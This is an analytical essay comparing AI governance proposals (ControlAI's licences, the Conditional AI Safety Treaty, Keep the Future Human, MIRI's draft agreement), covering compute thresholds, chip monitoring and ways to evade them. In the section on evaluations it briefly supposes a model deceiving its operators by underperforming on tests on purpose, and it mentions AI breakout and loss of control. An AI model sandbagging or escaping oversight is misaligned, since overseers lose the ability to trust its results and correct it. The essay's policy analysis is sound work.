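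To get a training licence under ControlAI's proposal, a company would submit a risk plan that matches the voluntary commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading companies promised to restrict development if a model's risks became unacceptable. The plan would have to explain how the company would shut down a system whose risks reached that point. The licence would make these commitments a condition of training.

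The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the same as the EU's, but the EU lets a provider train without waiting for approval. A run of that size takes 2,900 H100s about 100 days at 40% utilisation and costs about $12.5 million at $1.80 per chip-hour, so start-ups as well as the largest companies would have to apply. The threshold is still ten times the 10^24 FLOP at which the 2023 treaty would have banned training altogether. The brief doesn't specify whether compute used in post-training counts, which now makes a large difference for some models.

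A risk plan sounds easier to produce than the proof of safety that Miotti and Wasil wanted in 2023, but the brief in effect still requires proof. It prohibits developing any AI without a safety case, a robust argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities. Before training, there is no system to examine, so the developer would have to argue from its design and data. On the podcast, Miotti gave the example of a developer who can guarantee that the training data contained nothing about chemistry, so the model could not discuss it. A company training a general model on a large part of the internet can't offer that guarantee. Read strictly, the rule would stop most frontier runs, whatever the risk plan contained.

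The compute licence serves as the scheme's chip register, although it covers computing sites and not individual owners of chips. Anyone operating a data centre above 10^17 FLOP/s would need permission and would have to track the hardware and verify customers' identities, much as banks do. How inspectors could confirm those records is a separate problem.

The line is very low, because 100 H100s reach it at peak speed. Renting that many costs about $1.6 million a year. At 40% utilisation they deliver 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the time they would need to reach the training threshold is:

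10^25 FLOP / (4 × 10^16 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 8 years

A data centre just large enough to need a compute licence would, by itself, take more than three years to carry out a run that needs a training licence, even at its theoretical peak. ControlAI does not explain the gap between the two thresholds, and a critic could fairly object that many university departments and medium-sized companies would have to get permission for hardware that poses no danger of such a run.

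The best argument for a low compute-licence threshold is that a developer would have to combine many unlicensed sites to do a large training run. To train above 10^25 FLOP in 100 days using only unlicensed sites, it would need about 29 of them, each just below the threshold, all connected and working without loss. If the threshold were 10^18 FLOP/s, it would need only three. A developer might find three cooperative owners and build fast links between their sites, but would have a harder time with 29. A low compute-licence threshold also leaves room to tighten the training threshold. If better methods persuaded a regulator to reduce the training threshold to 10^24 FLOP, a site with 100 H100s could reach it in under ten months, and its operator would already hold a compute licence.

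Two details that the brief leaves open could change the threshold by a factor of two or more. It does not specify whether 10^17 refers to peak speed or to speed in real use, and if it means real use, sites with up to 250 H100s would be exempt at 40% utilisation. It also does not specify a number format, and 50 H100s would be enough to reach the threshold if speed is counted in 8-bit operations. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the same speed. If chips were five times as fast as an H100, the threshold would fall to 20 chips, which a small company might buy for ordinary business.

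Customer checks are useful against developers who rent computing power. Without them, a developer could split one large job among 30 cloud providers, each of which would see only an ordinary customer. Only the regulator could add up the pieces, and only if every provider identified its customers and reported how much compute each had used. The brief leaves the reporting duty implicit.

*The application licence.* A company that builds a product on a licensed model would need this third licence, which is meant to prevent it from turning an approved model into a more dangerous one. It addresses the weakness evident in Heim and Koessler's figures, that a little post-training can add a great deal of ability. Automatic approval keeps the burden small for an ordinary chatbot or translation tool. But someone has to decide whether a modification is significant, and the developer will know far more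 about that than the regulator. The requirement also applies only if the original model was licensed. A company that modifies a model trained at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would need no application licence, however much ability it added, unless the result broke one of the outright prohibitions.

### Who decides, and what follows a breach

The regulator would grant the licences. An AI Safety Board would define the thresholds, decide which capabilities require a licence, and be able to order the shutdown of a model or application. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise the Board on new capabilities and risks. ControlAI does not set a deadline for licensing decisions, provide an appeal procedure, or specify who would appoint the Board. A six-month wait could cost a company with thousands of idle chips nearly as much as a refusal.

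The prohibitions apply to every model, including those too small to need a licence. They repeat the four conditions of Phase 0: no superintelligence, no unbounded AI, no breakout from the designated environment and no AIs improving AIs. Under the general version, if a developer breached them, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it under criminal law. *A Narrow Path* would also let regulators dissolve a company and auction its assets in extreme cases.

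Neither version of the brief has a separate penalty for training without a licence or for lying in an application. The sanctions apply to breaches of the prohibitions, so a company that secretly trained a harmless model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would break the licensing rule but face no obvious punishment beyond an order to shut the model down. A legislature could easily add fines, and would need to, because a licensing scheme has to deter evasion.

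ControlAI's British version omits the sentence on sanctions. Its rule on breakout says that an AI must not escape its environment, whereas the general text says that it must not be *able* to. A British regulator might therefore have to wait until a system got out, rather than acting on a failed laboratory test. The British text would put the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and rename the Board the AI Security Board. It notes that the government had already promised to give the AI Security Institute a statutory footing.

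A LessWrong reader objected that the plan relies on the cloud provider or the developer to switch off a model in an emergency, and that either might hesitate because it would lose money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. But until chips contain a mechanism that responds directly to the regulator, somebody at the company has to carry out the order.

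### Whether the plan would work in China

The national phase assumes that each country can have a regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making". In 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, an AI safety group, invited people to look for ways the plan would fail. One participant applied it to China's political system and concluded that the assumption would not hold there.

The critic argued that in a one-party system, the central government, local officials and favoured companies can all put pressure on a regulator, which has little protection against any of them. The regulator might begin by overlooking some under-reporting on one training run and end up complicit in a forbidden one. The critic cited failed attempts to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s, and the government's halting of the financial company Ant Group's stock-market listing in 2020.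 The Ant case is evidence that politics directs regulation in China, but also that the state can stop one of its most powerful companies within days when its leaders want to. If the leadership wants a treaty to work, that ability may be worth more to the treaty than a regulator's legal independence.

The critic did not think the problem fatal, and proposed asking China for competence, transparency and outside inspection instead of independence. The critic's model was civil nuclear power, where IAEA inspectors work with Chinese agencies that sit inside party-led ministries. The precedent is weaker than it looks because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency that could visit only the data centres a government had offered would learn little about a secret training run.

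Local government could be a further obstacle even if Beijing were sincere. Local leaders gain from growth and investment, so they may protect an AI company that brings both. During the air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. A chip register could face the same problem, because it would depend on local reports about data centres that local officials had competed to attract. Central inspection worked in the pollution campaign and may work here too.

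Companies might cheat without official help. The critic imagined a laboratory that trains several models below the threshold on grey-market chips and then merges them into a much more capable one. This is the least convincing of the scenarios, because the critic offered no evidence that merged models would match a model from a single large run. The critic's stronger point is that the plan borrows from Western drug and nuclear companies, which have internal oversight committees because they fear lawsuits and regulators. Chinese technology companies have less to fear from either. Internal controls did not stop the retailer Pinduoduo from putting malicious code in its shopping app.

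The last objection is that China has reasons to comply while it depends on foreign chips and markets, but would lose much less by breaking the treaty once it can make enough advanced chips. The critic wanted inducements from the beginning, such as access to advanced chips, senior roles in GUARD and exclusive use of safety-tested models. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* summarises another entry from the same exercise, in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T also found too few incentives for states to sign, called the licensing framework inequitable and proposed oversight that begins with chip manufacture.

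Bilge and Kasten commented on a draft of the Chinese critique, but ControlAI does not seem to have published a formal reply. Miotti gave a partial answer in an interview with the Future of Life Institute before the exercise. He wanted verification to work even if states did not trust each other, so an international agency would check China's regulator whether or not it was independent. The critic would reply that the agency belongs to Phase 1, and until it exists other countries would have only the Chinese regulator's word. Moving inspection into the national phase would meet this objection, but it would require an international agreement before the first licences could inspire much confidence abroad.

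The critic thought that the United States and its leading laboratories might be a larger obstacle than China for now, since a country that leads in AI and has ready access to advanced chips already has little to lose by staying out.

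## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Countries that signed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would agree to pause training if governments' AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. Until then, companies could train models of any size, as long as they let auditors examine the large ones. The 2023 compute-cap treaty, by contrast, would require a leading AI country that signed it to stop work its companies are already doing.

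Otto Barten, who runs the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed the treaty in *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, published in Time in November 2024. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, reviewed others' proposals and then turned the treaty into a list of provisions.

### From a pause now to a pause later

Barten had earlier wanted an immediate pause. In a 2023 article, which he shared on LessWrong as otto.barten, he called a pause humanity's best bet for preventing extinction. By late 2024 he accepted that many people would find an immediate pause unpalatable, since AGI might still be a long way off and AI already does some good. But he also thought that one more breakthrough could bring AGI within a few months' training, so governments needed rules in place beforehand. He took the treaty's mechanism from the "if-then commitments"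 that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal *Science*, which take effect only when tests find a specified dangerous ability.

In the Time version, the signatories would include at least the United States and China. Each would halt "any potentially unsafe training" on its territory once AI came too close to escaping human control. Barten left the institutes to decide when that point had been reached, because they know how to test models and are independent of the companies. Training could continue for systems built for a single task, and for more general models whose developers showed that the risk of losing control of them was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which he gives as the accepted safety level for nuclear reactors.

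That is one chance in 50,000 per model per year. If 100 models each independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one loss of control over 20 years would be about 4%. That limit may not be strict enough for an accident that Barten thinks could end in extinction. Scholefield and colleagues cite a looser nuclear figure, the American regulator's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. The more immediate problem is that nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model anywhere near this precisely.

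The 2025 paper narrows the pause. The institutes would judge each model separately, for misuse as well as loss of control, and a state would have to pause only the models that fail. Companies would find this easier to accept. But if one company's model failed, a competitor could keep training a nearly identical model in a country whose institute judged it more leniently.

### The provisions

The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold above which the treaty's duties apply. They would also decide how to calculate it, including whether post-training counts, and could add other measures such as the number of parameters, the quality of the training data or the abilities a developer expects. Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody has an objective way to measure data quality and that abilities are hard to predict. They would not exempt a joint laboratory, and would ideally apply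 the same rules to military models.

*Model audits.* Public testers would evaluate models above the threshold during training and try to provoke harmful behaviour. They would need more than an ordinary user's black-box access, which shows only the model's answers. White-box access would let them inspect the model's parameters and internal activity, and retrain it slightly to see what it can be made to do. Grey-box access falls between the two. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development stopped. The institutes could also demand a safety case with a numerical limit on risk.

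The institutes would approve the intervals between tests, which would be better measured in FLOP than in days. A site with 100,000 H100s completes a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so monthly testing would miss the whole run. Even weekly testing would allow about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP between tests, more than twice the EU's threshold for an entire model.

*Security and governance audits.* Accredited private firms could check whether a developer protects its models from theft, because a thief could strip out the safety filters. They would also check its risk management procedures and its safety culture, a nuclear industry term for whether an organisation really gives safety priority. The IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could require these audits soon, without waiting for a treaty, because auditors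 already know how to do most of the work.

Cloud providers would check their customers' identities, as under ControlAI's compute licence, and report how much compute each customer uses, "to the best of their ability". Under this lenient standard, a provider that misses a customer splitting a run across several accounts could say that it had done its best.

*Chips and inspections.* States would trace chips through customs records, financial data and reports of sales, look for data centres by satellite and by their power use, and inspect sites. Some inspections would be routine, and others would follow a suspicion, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. An international body might carry out the inspections to reduce mistrust between states, but each state would still be responsible for enforcing the treaty at home. The provisions contain no penalty for a state that refuses to pause a model.

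### The survey of thresholds

Scholefield and colleagues do not suggest a compute threshold of their own. In the proposals they reviewed, the highest starting threshold is ten thousand times the lowest. The costs below assume H100s at $1.80 an hour and 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Regulation starts at | Cost of a run that size | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP | $1,250 | Proof of safeguards, then a ban from 10^24 |
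| Bilge | 10^23 | $125,000 | Only a joint laboratory may train |
| Robert Trager and others | 10^24 | $1.25 million | A training licence |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | $12.5 million | Evaluations decide whether development continues |

The figures are hard to compare because each triggers something different. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants development to stop worldwide, proposes the highest figure. But its threshold is also based on a model's number of parameters and whether its abilities are expected to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, so it now covers a great many models.

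The institutes could set a low compute threshold, because crossing it would trigger an audit and the developer could keep training in the meantime. Their staffing would limit how low they could set it. Any firm with about a million dollars to spend can pass 10^24 FLOP, and testers who need privileged access to each model could not keep up with thousands of models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave fewer models to examine, but the institutes would miss smaller models that a better training method had made dangerous.

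### Pausing on evidence or licensing in advance

Under a licensing system, a training run needs a regulator's approval before it starts, but under the conditional treaty it can go ahead unless a regulator stops it. A slow or unsure licensing authority can therefore hold up harmless models, while a slow institute under the treaty can let a dangerous one finish training.

Licensing is also easier to police than the conditional treaty. Trager and others would require cloud providers to turn away any customer without a licence, which is simple to check. The conditional treaty has no licences, so a provider can report a large job but has no reason to refuse it unless the institutes have already ordered a pause.

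The conditional treaty would rest on better evidence than licensing. A licensing authority has only the developer's plans and earlier models to judge by, whereas the institutes would test the partly trained model itself. They would also leave most developers alone, so a government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing. Barten made this case in May 2025 in *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an opinion piece for the South China Morning Post. He argued that a treaty solves the coordination problem because neither country has to restrain itself alone, and that a conditional treaty also solves the timing problem because it restricts nobody until the threat is close.

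The first claim is sound if each side can check on the other. The second is too strong, because someone still has to recognise when to stop, and the treaty merely assigns that job to the institutes. Until then, developers may go as close to the danger as they like, so the plan relies on the institutes noticing in time and on governments being able to stop a race at its most intense. An early, blunt limit leaves a margin for error that the conditional treaty lacks.

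The two approaches can be very similar if a licence needs renewing at set points during training, because the licensing authority then gets the same test results as the institutes would. The remaining difference is what happens when the results are unclear, and the treaty's provisions are inconsistent on this. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the duty to pause arises only when they "determine" that it does pose one. The treaty gives no instruction to an institute that is neither convinced nor able to prove unacceptable risk. Negotiators could settle this in a sentence. The first wording would make the treaty work much like a licence that must be renewed, while the second would let a developer continue training whenever testing methods were too limited to establish an unacceptable risk.

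### Whether evaluations could trigger a pause

Those gaps are large, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge them. Nobody knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Rewording a test question can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot "act as a 'certification' function". These limits matter less for a treaty that requires proof of danger before a pause than for one that requires proof of safety, but proof of danger is also hard to obtain.

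Luca Righetti, whose argument they report, points out that a model that fails a test of hard biology questions is probably no help to someone making a biological weapon, but a model that passes may still be no help, because laboratory work takes more than knowledge. He would first identify the evidence that would persuade politicians to intervene, then design tests to produce it, such as a controlled trial of whether untrained people can make a weapon with a model's help. Such a trial is slow, and if the model improves while it is running, the result will describe an old version.

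It is hard to think of an equivalent trial for loss of control that would be safe to run. Righetti's reassurance about failed tests is also weaker here, because it assumes the model is doing its best, and a model capable of deceiving its operators might do badly on purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers who studied the problem, compares loss of control to going bankrupt, gradually and then suddenly, and warns against expecting it to happen overnight with obvious warning signs. A gradual change gives testers more chances to notice something, but there is no particular day when a pause is clearly due.

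Companies have had some practice with triggers of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show it had crossed a danger threshold. The treaty has no instruction for the second case. The report's example of an if-then commitment also requires much less than a pause. If a model can meaningfully help novices create weapons of mass destruction, the developer tightens security, controls deployment and monitors use, but continues training.

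The tests for loss of control are further behind. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed loss-of-control risk assessment and secure evaluation facilities among the subjects that need research. Barten wrote in 2024 that all existing AI was "far below loss of control level". That may have been true, but no accepted test supported it, and the treaty would need one to determine when it was no longer true.

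There is better evidence on whether rival countries' testers would agree. They would have to trust one another's results, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in its own country. China has no single official institute, though several Chinese bodies do similar work. Barten (2025) insists that China must join the network of institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, gives some reason to think this could work. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said their results resembled his company's. This is a single comparison that relies on Clark's account, and nobody involved had to tell a government to stop its leading company.

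### Whether governments would pause their own companies

The American institute would mainly judge American models, and the US government would have to enforce its findings against an American company. Scholefield and colleagues say the institutes have "authority to pause development", but their provisions leave the pausing to states. An institute inside a ministry can find a risk unacceptable, and the ministry can still do nothing.

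According to X-Risk Daily (2026), a news digest, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers on 12 June 2026 to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most capable models. The order is good evidence that the government will act against a leading developer at short notice, but poor evidence that it would pause training, since keeping a model from foreigners protects a national lead and halting its training gives some of that lead away. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying of the AI race a month later that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". A president who believes this would want very strong evidence before he stopped an American training run.

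Companies can't easily make up for the lack of a treaty by pausing on their own. In June 2026 Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the appeal came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Whatever Anthropic's motives, rivals will distrust a pause proposed by a competitor. A public body would at least remove that reason for suspicion.

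Rivals would also profit from a unilateral pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race in which the follower starts six months behind and closes about a tenth of the gap each month by copying. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it within 12 months. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumed catch-up time of 12 months, but a leader would not need an exact figure to be worried. PauseAI similarly argues, without a model, that neither countries nor companies will risk their advantage for long unless others pause too. Barten's answer is that once the most powerful states have signed, each has its own reason to check that the others comply. He was a guest on the London Futurists podcast in May 2025 for *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty*, in which the hosts focused on how such a treaty could hold when cheating is tempting and hard to detect.

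His hope that trade talks would lead to a treaty has come partly true. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up talks between their governments on AI after a two-year freeze. For these talks, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends an exchange of technical practices and advises against an arms-control deal. The Carnegie Endowment also favours a narrow agenda, limited to the most extreme risks. That might still suit the conditional treaty, which needs the two countries to agree about dangerous models and little else.

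Scholefield and colleagues expect that the public may respond only to actual harm, so they would set up incident reporting first. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that fast progress on global rules may be possible only in a crisis. If so, the conditional treaty would be hard to time. Governments may see no reason to sign even a promise that requires little of them before a crisis, and afterwards they may want immediate restrictions rather than a promise to act later.

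The provisions also omit any rule for ending a pause. The institute that ordered it would presumably lift it once the developer had fixed the problem, but the other signatories would not have to agree. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the paper, lists further work on other risks and on whether safe AI could defend against unsafe AI, but not on how a pause would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares how existing treaties end or relax their limits and grades possible conditions for doing so with AI. Without an agreed condition, a government under pressure from its own companies could declare the problem fixed, and the others would have to choose between believing it and resuming training themselves.

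## Hard limits above the licence: Keep the Future Human and MIRI's draft agreement

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would stop a model only after testers had found something wrong with it. Two plans from 2025 would cap the size of training runs whatever the tests showed, and would keep a system of approvals for smaller runs. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* puts the cap at 10^27 FLOP. A draft agreement by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, puts it at 10^24.

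The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand because the two plans have different aims. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and leaves most other dangers to regulators and the courts. MIRI's researchers want to stop general-purpose AI from becoming any more capable until people know how to control it.

### Aguirre's ceiling and the tiers below it

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people should build AI tools but not AGI, which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A tool can have one or two of these properties, as a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A system with all three could replace people altogether, and he thinks the worst dangers begin with such systems.

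Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes caps on compute, starting at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference. Governments could adjust both caps. Companies would report every model that used more than 10^25 FLOP in training or ran at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. They would start with good-faith estimates every quarter, and would eventually have to attach cryptographic proof of the compute to each of a model's outputs.

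A run at the training ceiling would use 290,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation and cost about $1.25 billion at $1.80 per chip-hour. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that no system yet trained had used this much compute, so the ceiling would not have affected any existing model.

The speed limit applies to a finished model while it is running. Reaching the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would take 250,000 H100s working as one connected system at 40% utilisation. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a model's speed as the compute used for its next output divided by the time since the last one, and treat the total speed of the cluster as a good approximation. The approximation works for a single system, but a company with 500,000 chips might serve millions of separate customers and be well above 10^20 FLOP/s in total, while no single conversation came anywhere near it. The company would need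 to know whether the limit applies to its total or to each conversation.

The training ceiling also has two versions. In the main text, it covers all the compute behind an output, including the training of every model that contributed. Two models trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP each would be legal separately but could not work on the same answer. In the appendixes, the ceiling applies to each model separately, which would allow the pairing. The broader version prevents a developer from splitting a forbidden system into legal parts, but inspectors would have to trace which models contributed to an answer.

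Below the ceiling, the appendixes sort models by ability:

| Model | Needed before training | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on risk, with a permanent off switch |
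| Above either ceiling | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The need for a licence depends on a model's abilities, and only the ceiling depends on compute, so a large but narrow scientific model does not need a licence. But a developer must predict, before training, how well its model will perform. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and gives OpenAI's later o3 as an example of strong intelligence. A company that hoped, but was not sure, that its next model would both match experts and carry out long tasks unaided could plausibly claim the lower tier and train without approval.

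Aguirre expects a licensing agency to take years to create. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. Until then, he would rely on liability. Anyone who built or operated a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for the harm it did, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face prosecution in the worst cases. The rule would not apply if developers showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that its compute was at least ten times below the ceilings. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful straight away, but nobody could collect damages after a runaway superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that it is the wrong tool for the largest risks and that regulation must take over.

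### The order of steps

Keep the Future Human describes one way governments could put the ceilings into effect, starting with the United States alone. The executive branch would cite national security and ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies based in the United States, those doing business there, and those using chips manufactured there. It would reach further if it also named chips designed in the United States, since most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. The United States would press other countries to follow and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused.

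*Keep the Future Human* proposes that, within about a year, American regulators require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP in a government database and require chipmakers to add controls to their hardware and its software. To keep running, any fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote authority, which Aguirre calls a governor. Whoever held the hardware would report how much computation it had done.

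These thresholds fit together better than ControlAI's. A cluster of 1,000 H100s performs 10^18 FLOP/s at peak and would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months at that speed, or in nearly ten months at 40% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just too small to need permission would take almost 80 years to reach the ceiling. But Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The newer chips are faster, but a tenfold difference probably also reflects a switch to a shorter number format, so the law would have to specify which format to use when measuring speed.

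After the American measures, the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. Members would impose controls at least as strict as the American ones on their own chipmakers and restrict exports to states that stayed out. Finally, the chips would report directly to the agency, and each member would write the agreed limits into law. The agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers found ways to guarantee safety.

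The advantage of this order is that the first step needs no treaty. That step costs least while the ceiling is above what companies are planning, and more with every larger data centre they build. The threat to resume training gives other governments a reason to negotiate, but it also encourages a government that doubts American resolve to wait.

### What the chips would have to do

Aguirre wants the chips to enforce much of this. Many phones already contain a secret key that nobody can read out, and use it to refuse unapproved software or lock themselves after a theft. An AI chip with such a key could sign its messages to prove which chip sent them. A governor could then find the chip by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres.

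Each chip could also hold a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could count the FLOP it performs and stop at a set number until a new permit arrived, so a licence would lapse unless the governor renewed it. During training, the chips could produce a signed record of the code, data and compute used.

By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. China would probably not let an American company switch off its data centres. Aguirre suggests that several governors could share control, with a minimum number required to sign each permit. He thinks today's chips can support a first version, only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, and the governor could receive usage figures without seeing anyone's models or data.

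Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, was less confident about such controls in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk he gave while MIRI was still writing its draft. He said that they have "major security problems" with current chips, because a state that owns the chips may tamper with them. MIRI's plan therefore relies on inspectors inside the data centres until better hardware exists. Aguirre's first version might well hold companies to an American law, but it is much less convincing as a check on a government.

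Aguirre's plan limits what chips may do, but not how many a company or member state may hold or how many the factories may make. Its export controls apply only to states outside the agreement, so a member could keep adding chips under the governor's supervision, which would shorten its breakout time.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre acknowledges that a ceiling on compute is blunt and, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He also cites a study that found the cost of the same chip performance falling by about 30% a year. If that continued for ten years, a run at the ceiling would cost about $35 million instead of $1.25 billion, and the rules would apply to many more organisations. Better algorithms could make the ceiling useless sooner. He expects objections about privacy, and concedes that at the national level his plan looks a lot like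 "a nationalization of computation". He replies that he would rather see governments control computing power than merge with the AI companies and control the most powerful AI itself.

### MIRI's thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty of 15 articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They start from the argument, made in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A technical body would run the scheme day to day.

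The costs in the table assume H100s at 40% utilisation and $1.80 per hour.

| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Up to 3 | Up to $12,500 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | 3 to 290 | $12,500 to $1.25 million | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | More than 290 | More than $1.25 million | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 | More than 29 | More than $125,000 | Prohibited |

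Between the two main thresholds, the draft works as a very strict licence. Before a run starts, the developer must report an estimate of the run's FLOP and give the technical body access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.

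This is a lot of supervision for a run that can cost as little as $12,500. Scher and colleagues do not estimate how many runs a year would need approval or how many inspectors that would take. With too few inspectors, the wait for approval would in effect ban these runs too.

The draft's rules for counting operations and revising thresholds are more careful than the 2023 treaty's. A developer must count its actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so it cannot reduce the total by changing number format. If delay would be dangerous, the technical body's director can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The technical body can also grant exemptions for larger runs, subject to a veto by either government, whereas the If Anyone Builds It version requires a two-thirds vote.

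### Sixteen chips

MIRI's draft agreement would require every member to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a monitored facility and enter it in a register. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work on the same job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the rules.

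Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the largest unregistered cluster would need:

10^22 FLOP / (6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s) = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 FLOP / (6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and the faster 8-bit numbers. Their figures are safer to plan with, since the draft counts 8-bit operations in full. By either estimate, a small group could pass the lower threshold unnoticed in under three weeks, but would need years to pass the upper one. The drafters accept this because they think models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far been harmless.

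The post-training limit is much easier to evade. Sixteen chips could put 10^23 FLOP into improving a powerful model that anyone can download in six months at 40% utilisation, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. The threshold also applies to each post-training run, and the draft does not say that successive runs count together. Read literally, it would let a developer repeatedly train an old model in runs just below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Counting all the training a model has received since the agreement began would fix this on paper.

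In his August 2025 talk, Scher put the limit at eight H100s, which would double all these times. The published draft raised it to 16 but allows it to be lowered to eight again. A smaller limit means the authorities have to find more clusters, and the drafters expect finding them to become difficult below about 100 chips.

MIRI's draft agreement gives members 120 days to locate and consolidate all their clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. MIRI's own timetable is slower, covering clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. These dates are mostly based on how long each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. On MIRI's assumptions, 1,000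 H100s would take 11.7 days, so inspectors arriving on day 10 would be just in time. But the same chips could do 10^23 FLOP of forbidden post-training in little more than a day.

### Why the ceiling is so low, and what happens to existing models

The agreement's ceiling would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for setting the ceiling that low. First, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling that is too high could be fatal, while one that is too low would only mean lost benefits. Second, they want a margin for algorithmic progress made before the agreement takes effect or in spite of it. Scher compares the present course to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

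This argument supports caution but, like Miotti and Wasil's, does not justify 10^24 in particular. The drafters acknowledge this and call their numbers best guesses that need further study. They also point out that arms-control treaties have set limits below what states already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

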